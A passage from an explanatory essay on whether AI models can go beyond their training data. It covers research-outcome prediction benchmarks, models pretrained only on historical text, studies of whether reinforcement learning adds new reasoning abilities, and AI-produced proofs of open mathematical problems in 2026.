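Those outcomes carry at most one bit each, so together they carry at most 6,000 bits, less than a kilobyte. The same training raised the older GPT-3.5 only from 45.0% to 53.7%. Both facts suggest that GPT-4.1 already had most of the relevant knowledge and fine-tuning elicited it. However, so few bits could also be enough to teach a crude rule of thumb. Wen and colleagues had a model propose superficial features that might explain the predictions, and tested 289 of them. On average, the system was right 81.3% of the time when the feature pointed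 to the better idea and 68.5% when it pointed to the worse one, so shortcuts explain at most part of its success.

Paul Christiano expected models to do most of their useful thinking by imitating human reasoning, but that did not hold here. When the team fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to write out its reasoning first, accuracy was only 48%, though the model was learning from its own reasoning, which was probably poor. Still, the version that worked gave its supervisors a prediction without an argument they could follow.

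The comparison with people is less secure than the main result. Groups of five researchers, recruited for their knowledge of the topic, voted on 45 of the pairs and got 22 right, while the system got 29. Counting only the best individual on each topic, chosen after the fact, raises the human score to 27. The team also tested the system on 33 pairs involving unpublished ideas, which rules out contamination. It got 21 right, and random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time.

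*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports that small fine-tuned models can match or beat the best general ones at comparing research ideas, though so far only in language processing. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) draws on more than 2,600 records of AI experiments. Giving models lessons from earlier experiments in the same setting raised the rank correlation between their predictions and the results by 0.27, on a scale from −1 to 1. Such lessons could help more than switching models or allowing more time to reason. If so, even capable models lacked something that earlier experiments could supply, as Silver and Sutton would expect.

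### Knowing which results are predictable

Predictions are much less accurate outside such comparisons. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) contains 405 questions about physics, biology and chemistry experiments published after March 2025. Some questions offer three or four choices, but most require a number or an explanation. Without web search, the 15 models tested, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, got between 14% and 26% right. Human experts got about 20% right. The strongest models of late 2026 are newer and may do better.

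The experts rated how feasible it was to predict each outcome without running the experiment. They got about 5% right among the outcomes they considered impossible to predict and about 80% among those they considered easiest, so they could roughly tell which answers were derivable and which were undetermined. The models also did better on the questions that experts considered predictable, but the models' own feasibility ratings had almost no relation to their accuracy.

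This seems to contradict BrainBench, where models that were more confident were more often right, but the two teams measured confidence differently. Luo and colleagues calculated it from the difference in perplexity, while Sehwag and colleagues prompted models to rate their confidence from 1 to 5. A model's probabilities may contain information about its reliability that is missing from its self-ratings.

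The models tested in SciPredict also had trouble using information they had already learned. Adding background facts chosen by experts raised accuracy by about three percentage points on average, and nearly all models did better when those facts included ones they could already recall. When the models had to write the background themselves, most did worse than with no background at all.

### From choosing to proposing

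A person who chooses between two results starts with most of the work done. Somebody else has picked the question, designed the experiment and reduced the possible outcomes to two. How little remains can be put in bits. If both versions are equally likely and errors fall evenly on each, a judge who is right with probability a supplies

1 + a log₂ a + (1 − a) log₂(1 − a)

bits per question. For the models' 81.4% on BrainBench this comes to 0.31 bits, and for the experts' 63.4% to 0.05. The models contributed six times as much as the experts, but singling out one hypothesis from a billion would take 30 bits.

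Suppose a search like Swanson's finds 10,000 possible links between treatments and diseases, of which 10 are real, and a model judges each link correctly 80% of the time. It will approve 8 of the real links and about 2,000 of the others. Without the model, a researcher would need about 1,000 trials for each success. With it, they would need about 250, which is still far too many to be practical. The researcher could do better by testing only the links the model is most confident about, provided that those links are more likely to be real.

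Proposing a prediction also requires deciding what to ask. The BrainBench models didn't have to decide which brain region was worth studying, because the abstract already specified it.

### Models that stop at a chosen date

One way to test whether models can propose findings is to train one only on text from before a discovery and see whether it makes that discovery. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has suggested testing whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could arrive at general relativity, the theory of gravity Einstein completed in 1915.

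A modern model told to forget everything after 1911 might still use later knowledge. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), a survey of work on historical models, warns that such instructions do not reliably remove it. An experiment in *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) shows how much that knowledge can help. A 20-billion-parameter model had to identify which of two competing accounts reinterpreted a theory rather than merely adding to it. It was right 87% of the time when the historical episodes had their usual names, but 48% of the time, no better than chance, when the researchers disguised the episodes. Even then, it recognised relativity every time from the formula.

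So the model has to start from old text. The largest such model described so far is talkie, which has 13 billion parameters. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, trained it on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931. They tested whether it could write computer programs, which did not exist when that text was published. They showed it a few examples in the programming language Python and allowed it 100 attempts at each new problem. All its correct answers were single lines or small changes to the examples. The best one decoded a cipher that moves each letter five places forward, which required only changing a plus sign to a minus. Performance on this task improves slowly as models of this kind get larger.

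Keeping later information out of a model's training data is difficult. Old books can have modern introductions, libraries record some dates wrongly, and software that transcribes scanned pages can insert modern facts. Talkie has learned about the United Nations and the division of Germany. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) checks for such leaks with 2,344 dated events, and points out that a model can also learn about a pre-cutoff event from an account written long afterwards.

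In the most direct attempt at Hassabis's kind of test, the independent researcher Michael Hla trained a smaller model on text from before 1900, hoping it would produce quantum mechanics and both theories of relativity (张, 2026, *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, in China's *Science and Technology Daily*). Hla described observations to it, such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. He also gave it the thought experiment about a person in a falling lift that had helped Einstein towards general relativity. The model once replied that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta, but it mostly imitated the language of old physics without making sense of the problem.

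Hla's notes on the models give two more reasons for caution. According to *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, one version with 3.3 billion parameters was pretrained on 22 billion tokens of old text and then also trained with reinforcement learning on contradictions in physics, so its abilities may not come from pretraining alone. The standard base model's training data also included some text from after 1900, according to *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, which describes a more carefully filtered version.

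Even without leaks, the reply about pulses would be weak evidence of discovery. It stands out because modern readers know about photons. A reader in 1900 who went through all the model's answers would have had little reason to pick that one, and picking it is part of the work of extracting an answer. In a similar case, described in *Domain Adaptation and Reasoning Frameworks in Language Models* (2026), a tiny model whose training text placed the Earth at the centre of the universe occasionally wrote that the Earth moves, but never reasoned its way to that conclusion.

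These failures are weak evidence about what a stronger model could do. Levine and colleagues think they can collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. There may never be enough writing from before 1911 to pretrain a model comparable to the best current ones.

### What Einstein had to go on

In *LLMs can't jump* (2026), Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues that more text would not be enough. He distinguishes deduction, which draws consequences from premises, from induction, which generalises from many cases. Einstein had too few observations for induction, and he could not deduce his axioms because deduction starts from axioms. He had to invent a hypothesis, which takes abduction. Zahavy accepts that a language model might have worked out the consequences of Einstein's assumptions, but thinks it is structurally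 incapable of coming up with those assumptions.

The history supports the first half of this argument, that data were scarce, better than the second. A model could propose many sets of axioms, most of them bad, and sort them using a result in the 1911 literature. Astronomers had known for decades that Mercury's orbit turns about 43 seconds of arc per century faster than Newton's theory predicts. A theory that gave this number without any adjustment would have stood out, even to a reader who had never heard of Einstein. The model would also have a good deal of help, since Einstein had published special relativity and the basic idea behind the lift before the cutoff.

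Fitting Mercury's orbit would have made such a theory a strong candidate, but it would still have needed testing against a new measurement. In 1911 Einstein calculated that the Sun's gravity should bend passing starlight by 0.83 seconds of arc. His finished theory of 1915 doubled the figure to about 1.7. Nobody had measured the bending by 1911, so only Einstein's lower figure would have been in print for a model with a cutoff that year. Astronomers confirmed the higher figure by photographing stars near the Sun during the eclipse of 1919.

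## Whether reinforcement learning brings out abilities or adds them

Nearly every capable language model goes through reinforcement learning (RL) after pretraining, so its abilities don't show what pretraining alone supplied. Suppose a base model solves a problem once in 200 attempts, and solves it nearly every time after RL. The ability was already there in some form, and RL made a rare success common. That would support the view that pretraining supplies knowledge and later training draws it out. But if RL leads to solutions that the base model would practically never have produced, the model has learned them from its own experience, as Silver and Sutton would expect.

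RL can add abilities, since AlphaZero started from random weights and had no abilities to bring out. The dispute is about language models, and mostly about RL in which the reward is based on an answer key or a set of tests.

### Counting successes over many attempts

Researchers compare models before and after RL by pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Making exactly k attempts at each problem gives a noisy result. They therefore make a larger number of attempts, n, count the correct ones, c, and calculate the chance that k attempts picked at random from the n would include a correct one:

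pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n, so the fraction is the share of choices that contain only wrong attempts. If 2 of 10 attempts are correct and k is 3, there are 120 choices, and 56 of them contain only wrong attempts. Pass@3 is then 1 − 56/120, or about 53%, while pass@1 is 20%. The score on a test is the average pass@k over all problems.

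The ranking of two models can reverse as k, the number of attempts per problem, grows. For example, one model might always solve half of the problems and never solve the rest, while another has a 5% chance of solving any given problem on each attempt. The first scores 50% at every k, but the second rises from 5% at k = 1 to about 96% at k = 64.

### Base models catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this kind of crossover between RL-trained models and the models they started from. They tested models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The RL-trained models did better with one attempt, but the originals overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. In one experiment, the team trained Qwen2.5-7B on difficult mathematics and tested it on other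 problems from the same collection:

| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The team also used the 2024 problems of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students. A 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. Its RL-trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. Yue and colleagues conclude that RL makes a model more likely to use reasoning it already had, but loses some solutions the model could otherwise have found. By contrast, a model trained on a stronger model's written reasoning beat its base model at every k. So training can raise pass@k at large k when there is something new to learn from.

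Lucky guesses probably inflate the AIME scores, but they do not explain the whole pattern. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that printed random numbers in that range would solve about 23% of the problems in 256 attempts and 64% in 1,024, the largest number Yue and colleagues used for their pass@k scores. They therefore removed the AIME problems that looked easy to guess and read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest of the rest. The base model had produced sound reasoning for five of the six problems they could judge, and the RL-trained model for four of six. The crossover also appeared in programming, where a guess will hardly ever pass all the tests.

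A practitioner's report, *What Broke & Why* (2026), describes a similar crossover in a 14-billion-parameter model. RL raised pass@1 by 2.1 points, while pass@64 fell from 66.7% to 63.3%. On a test of 30 problems, that fall would equal one problem.

### Why rare solutions are hard to reinforce

The most common RL method in these studies, GRPO, has the model attempt each problem several times and compares the attempts with one another. Attempt i, with reward rᵢ, gets the advantage

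Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

and training makes attempts with positive advantages more likely and those with negative ones less likely. If one attempt in eight is correct, it gets an advantage of about 2.6 and each of the others about −0.4. If all eight fail, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model that solves a problem once in a million attempts would almost never see a success to learn from. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) reports that a run learned a new action only after enough groups of attempts in which that action had won, and that the researchers could calculate the required number before training.

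Even a solution that does turn up may lose out to a more familiar one. Yao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary*, analyse a single choice between possible next tokens. In simplified form, the expected change in the score z of token v, from which the model computes the token's probability π(v), is

Δz(v) ∝ π(v) × [A(v) − average advantage]

Because the change in a token's score is proportional to its probability π(v), training hardly changes the score of a rare token, however good it is. Suppose a model uses a familiar method 50% of the time, a useless one 49% and an excellent one 1%. The familiar method succeeds half the time, the useless one never and the excellent one always, so the average success rate is 26%. The familiar method beats that average by 0.24, and its score rises in proportion to 0.5 × 0.24 = 0.12. The excellent method beats it by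 0.74, but its score rises in proportion to only 0.01 × 0.74 = 0.007, so the model increasingly favors the familiar method. Once the model uses the familiar method 98% of the time and each of the others 1%, the average is 50%. The familiar method no longer beats the average, so its score stops rising, while the excellent method's score still grows. On this account, short training narrows what a model can do and longer training can widen it again, provided that the model still tries the better method occasionally.

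### Longer training and help from a teacher

ProRL, which Nvidia researchers introduced in 2025, continued RL for much longer than usual and took steps to keep the model's answers varied. Its developers reported that the trained model solved problems that the starting model could not. Several of them then worked on a more extensive test, Wu, Xuan and colleagues' *The Invisible Leash?* (2025), which allowed 1,024 to 16,384 attempts per question in its main comparisons. Across about 3,400 questions, the second version of the ProRL model solved 48 that the starting model never solved, but failed on 175 that the starting model had solved.

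On a difficult task of colouring the points of a network, an earlier version of the ProRL model was right on the first attempt 96% of the time, and the starting model 12%. Both reached 100% within 2,048 attempts. On three other kinds of puzzle, the ProRL model was still ahead at the largest number of attempts tested. So longer RL sometimes extends what a model can solve, though in this comparison the model lost more than it gained.

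Two things make the comparison less clear. The starting model had already learned from the reasoning of a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, so its successes don't all come from pretraining. Also, with 8,192 attempts at each AIME 2024 problem, the starting model solved 93% of the problems and the ProRL model solved 83%, but random guessing would be expected to solve practically all of them. With that many attempts, a higher score may only mean that a model gives more varied answers.

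Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to deal with problems from which a model learns nothing. They had the model attempt each training problem up to 256 times to find those it could barely solve or just failed to solve. A teacher model then wrote solutions to 20 of these problems, and the student model trained on the solutions before ordinary RL. The team repeated the cycle three times, remeasuring the student's abilities each time.

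Across five starting models and three tests, training in stages raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points, while ordinary RL alone lowered it by 0.5 points. Of 538 problems that the starting models failed to solve in 256 attempts, the trained models solved 226, though they no longer solved 38 that the starting models had solved. This is good evidence that training in stages can expand the range of problems a model can solve, but not that RL can do so alone, because the teacher's solutions added outside information.

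Some of the improvement may also have come from models learning to finish their attempts. One starting model, itself a reasoning model, solved only 17% of the AIME 2024 problems with 256 attempts at each, which is worse than random guessing. Many of its attempts may have ended without an answer. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) tries to separate learning to finish from gaining new knowledge. It counts a gain as new knowledge only if the original model finished all eight of its attempts at a problem and got every one wrong. By this standard, RL rarely extended what models could solve.

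### Tasks with many steps

The results look different when a model has to act, observe what happens and act again. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) varied the number of attempts and the number of interactions allowed in each. On tasks that required combining several uses of a search tool, RL extended what the models could solve, mainly by improving how they reasoned about what they found. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) found that RL-trained agents stayed ahead of their original models as the number of attempts increased. This held for three RL methods and several kinds of model, on tasks that included programming over several rounds.

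A simple calculation shows why long tasks might differ. Suppose a task takes 50 steps, and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time will complete the task about once in 70,000 attempts. If RL raises that to 98%, the model will complete it more than a third of the time. RL would have made the task feasible by making the model more reliable at steps it could already do.

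Much of the disagreement about what RL adds is about what to count as an ability. If RL makes a model more reliable at steps it could already do, the model may complete tasks it used to fail. That is a new ability if we judge by whole tasks, but only a more reliable use of existing skills if we judge by steps. These gains can also build on each other during training, because a model that has mastered steps it used to get right only occasionally can start to solve longer problems and learn from those. So even if RL only reinforces attempts that succeed, it could eventually teach a model to do much more than it could at the start.

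### Getting the improvement without training

If RL mostly makes a model favour answers it already considers likely, a better way of choosing among the base model's answers should work about as well. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tested this with a method called power sampling. If the base model gives a complete response x the probability p(x), power sampling aims to produce it with probability proportional to

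p(x)^α

where α was 4 in their main experiments. This resembles lowering the temperature, but a low temperature sharpens the choice of each token separately, while power sampling sharpens the choice of whole responses. Suppose a model begins a solution with algebra 40% of the time and always continues in the same way. Otherwise it begins with a guess, then continues in one of three equally likely ways, each with an overall probability of 20%. At the corresponding low temperature, it would begin with algebra only about 16% of the time, because guessing is the more likely first step. With power sampling it would do so about 84% of the time, because the algebraic solution is the most likely complete response.

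Nobody can calculate p(x)^α for every possible response, so the method approximates it. The model writes part of a response, picks a random point in it and rewrites everything after that point. The method then keeps either the old or the new version, using a rule based on their probabilities. The model repeats this ten times for each block of text before it extends the response. The full process took about nine times as many tokens as writing a response once.

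For the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the share of correct answers at the first attempt was:

| Test | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| Programming | 32.9% | 51.2% | 57.3% | 53.7% |
| Graduate-level science | 27.8% | 35.3% | 38.9% | 39.9% |

Power sampling beat RL at programming, possibly because the RL training had used only mathematics problems. On mathematics, lowering the temperature alone produced two-thirds of the improvement from RL. Power sampling also needs no answer key, because it uses only the model's own probabilities. This is an advantage on questions that nobody can check, but the method works only if the model assigns higher probability to correct responses than to wrong ones.

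### Changing a few tokens

That condition seems to fail on harder problems. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested power sampling on AIME problems and found no consistent improvement over taking the most probable token each time. Responses also became more repetitive, and the share with no final answer rose from 12% to 22%. On easier competition mathematics, power sampling recovered 18% to 27% of the RL improvement. This is less than Karan and Du found, partly because Zhang and colleagues compared it with sampling at a fairly low temperature, which already helps.

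The main experiment measured how many of a model's choices RL has to change. RL training raised Qwen3-4B-Base's score on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. The base model then wrote solutions while the RL-trained model also predicted each next token. When the two models agreed on the most probable token, the base model chose as usual. When they disagreed, at about 4% of tokens, the RL-trained model chose instead. This raised the base model's score to 18.4%, which is 90.5% of the improvement from RL.

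The RL-trained model usually begins with "Alright", and just making the base model begin the same way raised its score to 13.2%, which accounted for 35% of the improvement. The later changes contributed more, and most of them were ordinary changes of wording. The RL-trained model also writes "Wait" fairly often before checking its work, but a rule that inserted "Wait" at fixed kinds of places lowered the base model's score to 4.5%, so the model evidently has to stop and check at the right points.

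The base model chose 96% of the tokens, but that percentage does not measure how much it contributed to the result. A response contained about 6,200 tokens, so the RL-trained model chose roughly 250 of them, and each choice affected everything that followed. A chess beginner who could ask a grandmaster about one move in 25 would win many more games without already having a grandmaster's ability. When the researchers used the base model's own most probable token at the same places, after the same opening word, the score was only 14.7%. Zhang and colleagues say that their results do not show whether RL creates lines of reasoning that the base model lacks. With 256 attempts, the base and RL-trained models each solved about 61% of the problems.

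In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) applied the same sparse autoencoder to a 1.5-billion-parameter model at 13 points in RL training. A sparse autoencoder breaks a network's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. The features that grew stronger mostly marked arithmetic signs, breaks between steps and the boundaries of formulas. Strengthening these features in the original model, without any RL, raised its score from 5.0% to 19.2%, compared with 17.5% after RL.

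That score counted only correct answers in the required format. Accuracy regardless of format changed much less, so most of the early improvement came from putting answers in the required format. A further 2,000 training steps raised accuracy regardless of format from 30.0% to 40.8%, which looks like a gain in reasoning.

In a separate test, a mathematics model got 29 problems wrong before RL and right afterwards. The pre-RL model still solved all 29 within 64 attempts. However, these were grade-school word problems, and it was already right in about 24% of single attempts. The result fits the view that RL brings out existing abilities, but it is weak evidence about problems that a base model almost never solves.

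### What a rare success proves

A success at large k shows that a model can produce a correct answer, but someone still has to recognise it. Picking out one correct attempt in 256 takes 8 bits of outside information. Identifying an AIME answer without the model's help takes only about 10 bits, because the answer is one of 1,000 numbers. If a model gives the correct number once in 256 attempts, most of the information needed to find it came from the answer key. A sound written solution is much better evidence of ability, because random guessing would almost never produce one. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) also warns against treating pass@k as a direct measure of the reasoning available to a model, particularly when there are few possible answers.

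When there is no answer key, the obvious substitute is the model's most common answer. In 16 attempts at each of the 30 problems from AIME 2024, Zhang and colleagues' base model gave the correct answer at least once for 11 problems, but its most common answer was correct for only 5. The correct answers to the other six would have been of little use to a supervisor who couldn't check them.

RL needs correct answers too, but only for the training problems. In Yue and colleagues' experiment, the model's first-attempt accuracy on problems outside its training set rose from 10% to 28% after RL, without anyone picking out its best attempts. So even if RL gave it no new solutions, it had become better at choosing among the ones it could produce. That ability could matter most on superhuman tasks, but supervisors would need some reason to think it carries over from problems they can check to problems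 they can't.

It is also unclear how far these results apply to the strongest models. The studies used models with at most 32 billion parameters and tested them mostly on contest mathematics. The leading companies apply more RL to larger models and don't release the base models, so outside researchers cannot make the same comparison. A stronger base model might occasionally solve many more problems, giving RL more to build on, or it might already be able to do most of what RL could teach it. The contest problems also all have known solutions, and a base model may have read many similar ones.

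## What AI proofs of open problems show about computation

Open problems in mathematics show how far a model can get beyond its training corpus by computing. A model may have read the solution to a contest problem, but nobody has written down the solution to an open one. That solution can usually still be derived from known axioms, without laboratory work. In the autumn of 2026, AI models solved several hundred open problems, including some of the most famous.

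### OpenAI's October release

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 372 mathematical results. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson writes in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that they came from the company's latest internal model, not from a system built for the purpose. OpenAI tried the model on about 4,000 problems and used an average of about three hours of computing for each problem it solved. If the failed attempts took as long, OpenAI used about 32 hours of computing in total for each solved problem.

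The model solved roughly one problem in eleven on a single attempt, so picking out the successes took about 3.4 bits of outside information per solution. A proof of this kind takes many thousands of bits to write down, so nearly all of each proof came from the model and its hours of computing.

One result was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which is about NP-hard problems. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), Lance Fortnow gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Anyone with the data can quickly check a proposed group, but nobody knows how to find one much faster than by trying every group.

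The conjecture concerns long lists of equations such as x₁ − x₂ = 3, in arithmetic that wraps around like the hours on a clock. If some set of values satisfies all the equations, it is easy to find by choosing a value for one variable and working out the others in turn. But if 1% of the equations are wrong, an error early in the chain makes the later values wrong too. The conjecture is that finding values that satisfy even 1% of the equations is then NP-hard, provided the arithmetic wraps around at a large enough number. The conjecture implies that for many practical optimisation problems, even slightly beating a standard approximation method is NP-hard.

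OpenAI also proved L = BPL, which means that random choices don't let a program with very little memory solve any more problems. For example, a program that can remember where it is in a huge maze, but not where it has been, will very probably find the exit if it wanders at random for long enough. Omer Reingold proved in 2005 that a program with that little memory can find the exit without randomness, and L = BPL extends this to every problem that such programs can solve reliably with random choices.

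The Unique Games proof and some of the other results came with versions that the proof checker Lean can verify. Checking matters even for a model this strong, because a sign error forced the retraction of a partial result on the Hodge conjecture, another famous open problem.

### The permanent and the determinant

On 23 November Anthropic released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, and OpenAI released its own later that day. Both have Lean versions. Fortnow explains the result in another post on Computational Complexity, *VP ≠ VNP*. A square table with rows (a, b) and (c, d) has the determinant ad − bc and the permanent ad + bc. For larger tables, both are sums of products, with one product for every way of choosing one entry from each row and column. The determinant subtracts half the products.

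A table with 30 rows has about 2.7 × 10³² such products. The minus signs make a shortcut possible, so a computer can find the determinant with about 9,000 multiplications. For the permanent, the best known method takes about 2ⁿ steps for a table with n rows, which is a billion for 30. Leslie Valiant conjectured in the late 1970s that no method built from additions and multiplications can compute the permanent in a number of steps that grows only as a power of n. Anthropic's proof shows that the number of steps is at least

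2^(c (log n)^(4/3))

for some positive constant c. Any power nᵏ equals 2^(k log n), and however large k is, (log n)^(4/3) eventually overtakes k log n. OpenAI's proof has 5/4 in place of 4/3, which is slightly weaker but also enough.

Anthropic's proof mostly uses existing techniques. It splits the problem into two cases using a variant of Volker Strassen's asymptotic spectrum, then handles one with a standard kind of argument about matrix rank and the other with diagonalization. Georg Cantor used diagonalization in 1891 to show that no list can contain every infinite sequence of 0s and 1s, because one can always build a sequence that differs from the first listed sequence in its first digit, from the second in its second digit, and so on. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, gives his early impression that the two companies' proofs use similar techniques. Neither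 uses geometric complexity theory, a research programme that mathematicians had developed with this question as its first target. If the companies worked independently, the similarity suggests that the published mathematics already pointed quite strongly to this approach, though few people had been exploring it.

### The Riemann hypothesis

Bernhard Riemann's hypothesis of 1859 is about the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) explains that the hypothesis places all the function's non-trivial zeros on a single line, which gives the best possible bound on how far the number of primes can be from its expected value. For example, there are 78,498 primes below a million, and the standard estimate is about 78,628. The hypothesis implies that this estimate is off by at most about 550, and it gives similar bounds for numbers far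 too large for anyone to count the primes below them. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that an earlier AI proof had shown that the zeros are at most 3/8 away from the line.

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found a full proof of the Riemann Hypothesis with Claude and released it on 20 November, only as 17 million lines of Lean. The communities behind Lean and its shared mathematics library, Mathlib, certified the proof the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Volunteers compiled the code, confirmed that it proves the statement experts had agreed on, and ran the result through several independent checkers. Two of the checkers have themselves been proved unable to accept a false proof.

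The number theorist Michael Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, found that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. So the answer was certainly derivable from those axioms, and no new fact about the world went into it. Five days after the release, Claude and a group at Anthropic had cut the proof to about 76,000 lines. Blind search could not have found even this shorter proof. If each line required only one choice between two options, there would be 2^76,000 candidates, a number with almost 23,000 digits.

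The argument is based on one that Sergei Stepanov used in 1969 for an easier relative of the Riemann hypothesis, about the number of solutions to equations in finite number systems. Stepanov built a polynomial that has a zero repeated M times at every solution. A polynomial of degree d has at most d zeros, counting repeats, so there can be at most d/M solutions. This method is hard to adapt to whole numbers because they have no obvious counterpart to a repeated zero. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's account of how he and Claude got past this. They had been looking at chains of theta lifts, an established construction in number theory, in which each lift would play the role of one repetition. For a sum over numbers up to X, Claude suggested a chain of length √X, which Alpöge expected to astonish other mathematicians.

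### How much a person contributed

Alpöge says that he steered the work towards the right setting, that Claude far outpaced him near the end, and that he has little mastery of some of the mathematics involved. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, the critic Gary Marcus (2026) stresses the months of expert guidance and doubts that current AI could have done the work alone. In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, a number theorist who blogs as Persiflage (2026) cannot tell how much was due to Alpöge's skill and how much to better models and more computing, but suspects some of both.

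Marcus's objection is fair for the Riemann hypothesis, where Alpöge's help is hard to measure and was probably essential. It has less force against the October results. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Torres, 2026) summarises a *Quanta Magazine* report that most of those results came from a single prompt, which makes them better evidence of what a model can derive by itself.

The Riemann proof also drew on very new text. The timeline Mowshowitz describes begins with a result in OpenAI's October release and ends on 16 November. A model that finished pretraining before October could not have learned that result from its training data, so someone had to supply it or the model had to rediscover it.

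### New constructions from old parts

Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who is married to Aaronson, had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture since about 2009. On the evening of the release, she wrote to him that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code". A code here is a way of writing a message with enough redundancy that someone can test it by reading only a few places. Researchers had used several such codes to prove problems NP-hard, but not this one.

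Moshkovitz then studied the proof for several weeks with Khot, who proposed the conjecture, and other colleagues. In the abstract reproduced in *Talk by Dana Moshkovitz* (Aaronson, 2026), she calls the new code "Hadamard with a noise test". The Hadamard code is one of the oldest in the field, and a noise test, roughly, checks whether a code's values survive small random changes. Her two descriptions are compatible, since people also make most new constructions from existing parts. The Riemann proof also seems to be built from existing parts. Torres cites the number theorist Filippo Nuccio's remark that it draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years, and Rubinstein has listed the published results it uses.

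These constructions are some evidence against Zahavy's argument that language models cannot invent hypotheses. Nobody can deduce a useful code from the statement of the conjecture, so one has to guess a design and check whether it works, which is close to what Zahavy means by abduction. But he was thinking of new physical axioms, and a mathematician can test a guess without waiting for a physical observation.

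Some of the autumn's results contradicted what a model would have learned from the corpus. For about half a century, researchers had conjectured that checking whether any three of n numbers add up to zero takes essentially n² steps. An Anthropic model supplied the crucial idea for a method that takes about n^1.9992. This saves only about 1% of the steps for a million numbers, but it disproves the conjecture. Later in October, an OpenAI model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, another widely used assumption about how hard problems are. Silver's imaginary model in a flat-Earth society could not correct its society's mistake without access to the world, but in mathematics a long enough calculation can reveal a mistake without such access.

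### Tracing a published number to its source

In principle, computing could also settle some questions about history. Widely used US cryptography standards define certain elliptic curves using published numbers called seeds. The National Security Agency (NSA) supplied the seeds for a standard adopted in 2000 but did not explain them, and some people suspected a hidden weakness. How a seed was produced determines whether computing alone can trace it to its source.

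Suppose somebody published a 160-bit number made with a well-known random number generator, started from a computer's clock. If the clock counts seconds, ten years contain about 315 million starting values, and a program can try them all. A wrong starting value would have practically no chance of producing the published number, so a match would confirm the right one. But if the number came from physical noise, such as radioactive decay, no amount of computing could reconstruct how it arose.

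### Working an answer out and already having it

The proofs show that models can find new theorems without observing the physical world, but not that human text was enough to train them. If a model became good at proofs by attempting millions of them and learning which ones a checker accepted, it would have learned from experience in Silver and Sutton's sense.

The proofs also don't suggest that a pretrained model already had the answers. The October solutions took hours of computing, and the Riemann proof took weeks of work with an expert. This fits Christiano's expectation that models will do much of their most useful thinking in steps. Asking a model what it can derive may not give an accurate answer either. Mowshowitz describes an exchange in which Claude estimated a 0.05% chance of such an effort succeeding within 40 days. That may not have been the version of Claude that worked on the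 proof, but a model with the proof in its weights might have given a higher estimate.

Computing has limits in mathematics as well. OpenAI's model failed on about nine problems in ten, and Fortnow doesn't expect anyone or anything to settle P versus NP in his lifetime. The standard axioms of set theory don't even determine the answers to some mathematical questions. For example, the Busy Beaver number BB(n) is the longest time that a certain simple type of program with n internal states can run before it stops. Recent AI-assisted work showed that these axioms cannot settle the value of BB(230).

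Outsiders don't know how much of the models' mathematical skill came from pretraining and how much from reinforcement learning, what problems and proofs the later training included, or how many of those proofs other models had written. Only the companies can run a direct test, which would give the base model the same 4,000 problems and the same amount of computing, and use a proof checker to pick out any successes.

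## Whether science is held back by missing experiments or by unused data

Mathematicians can prove a theorem without observing anything, but biologists usually have to test their ideas. People disagree about what mostly holds back sciences like biology. Some think it is a lack of experiments, in which case a better reasoner would soon run out of results to reason about. Others think existing data imply far more than anyone has noticed, as Swanson thought was true of medical papers. If they are right, a model could make many discoveries just by learning from those data.

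### The case for experiments

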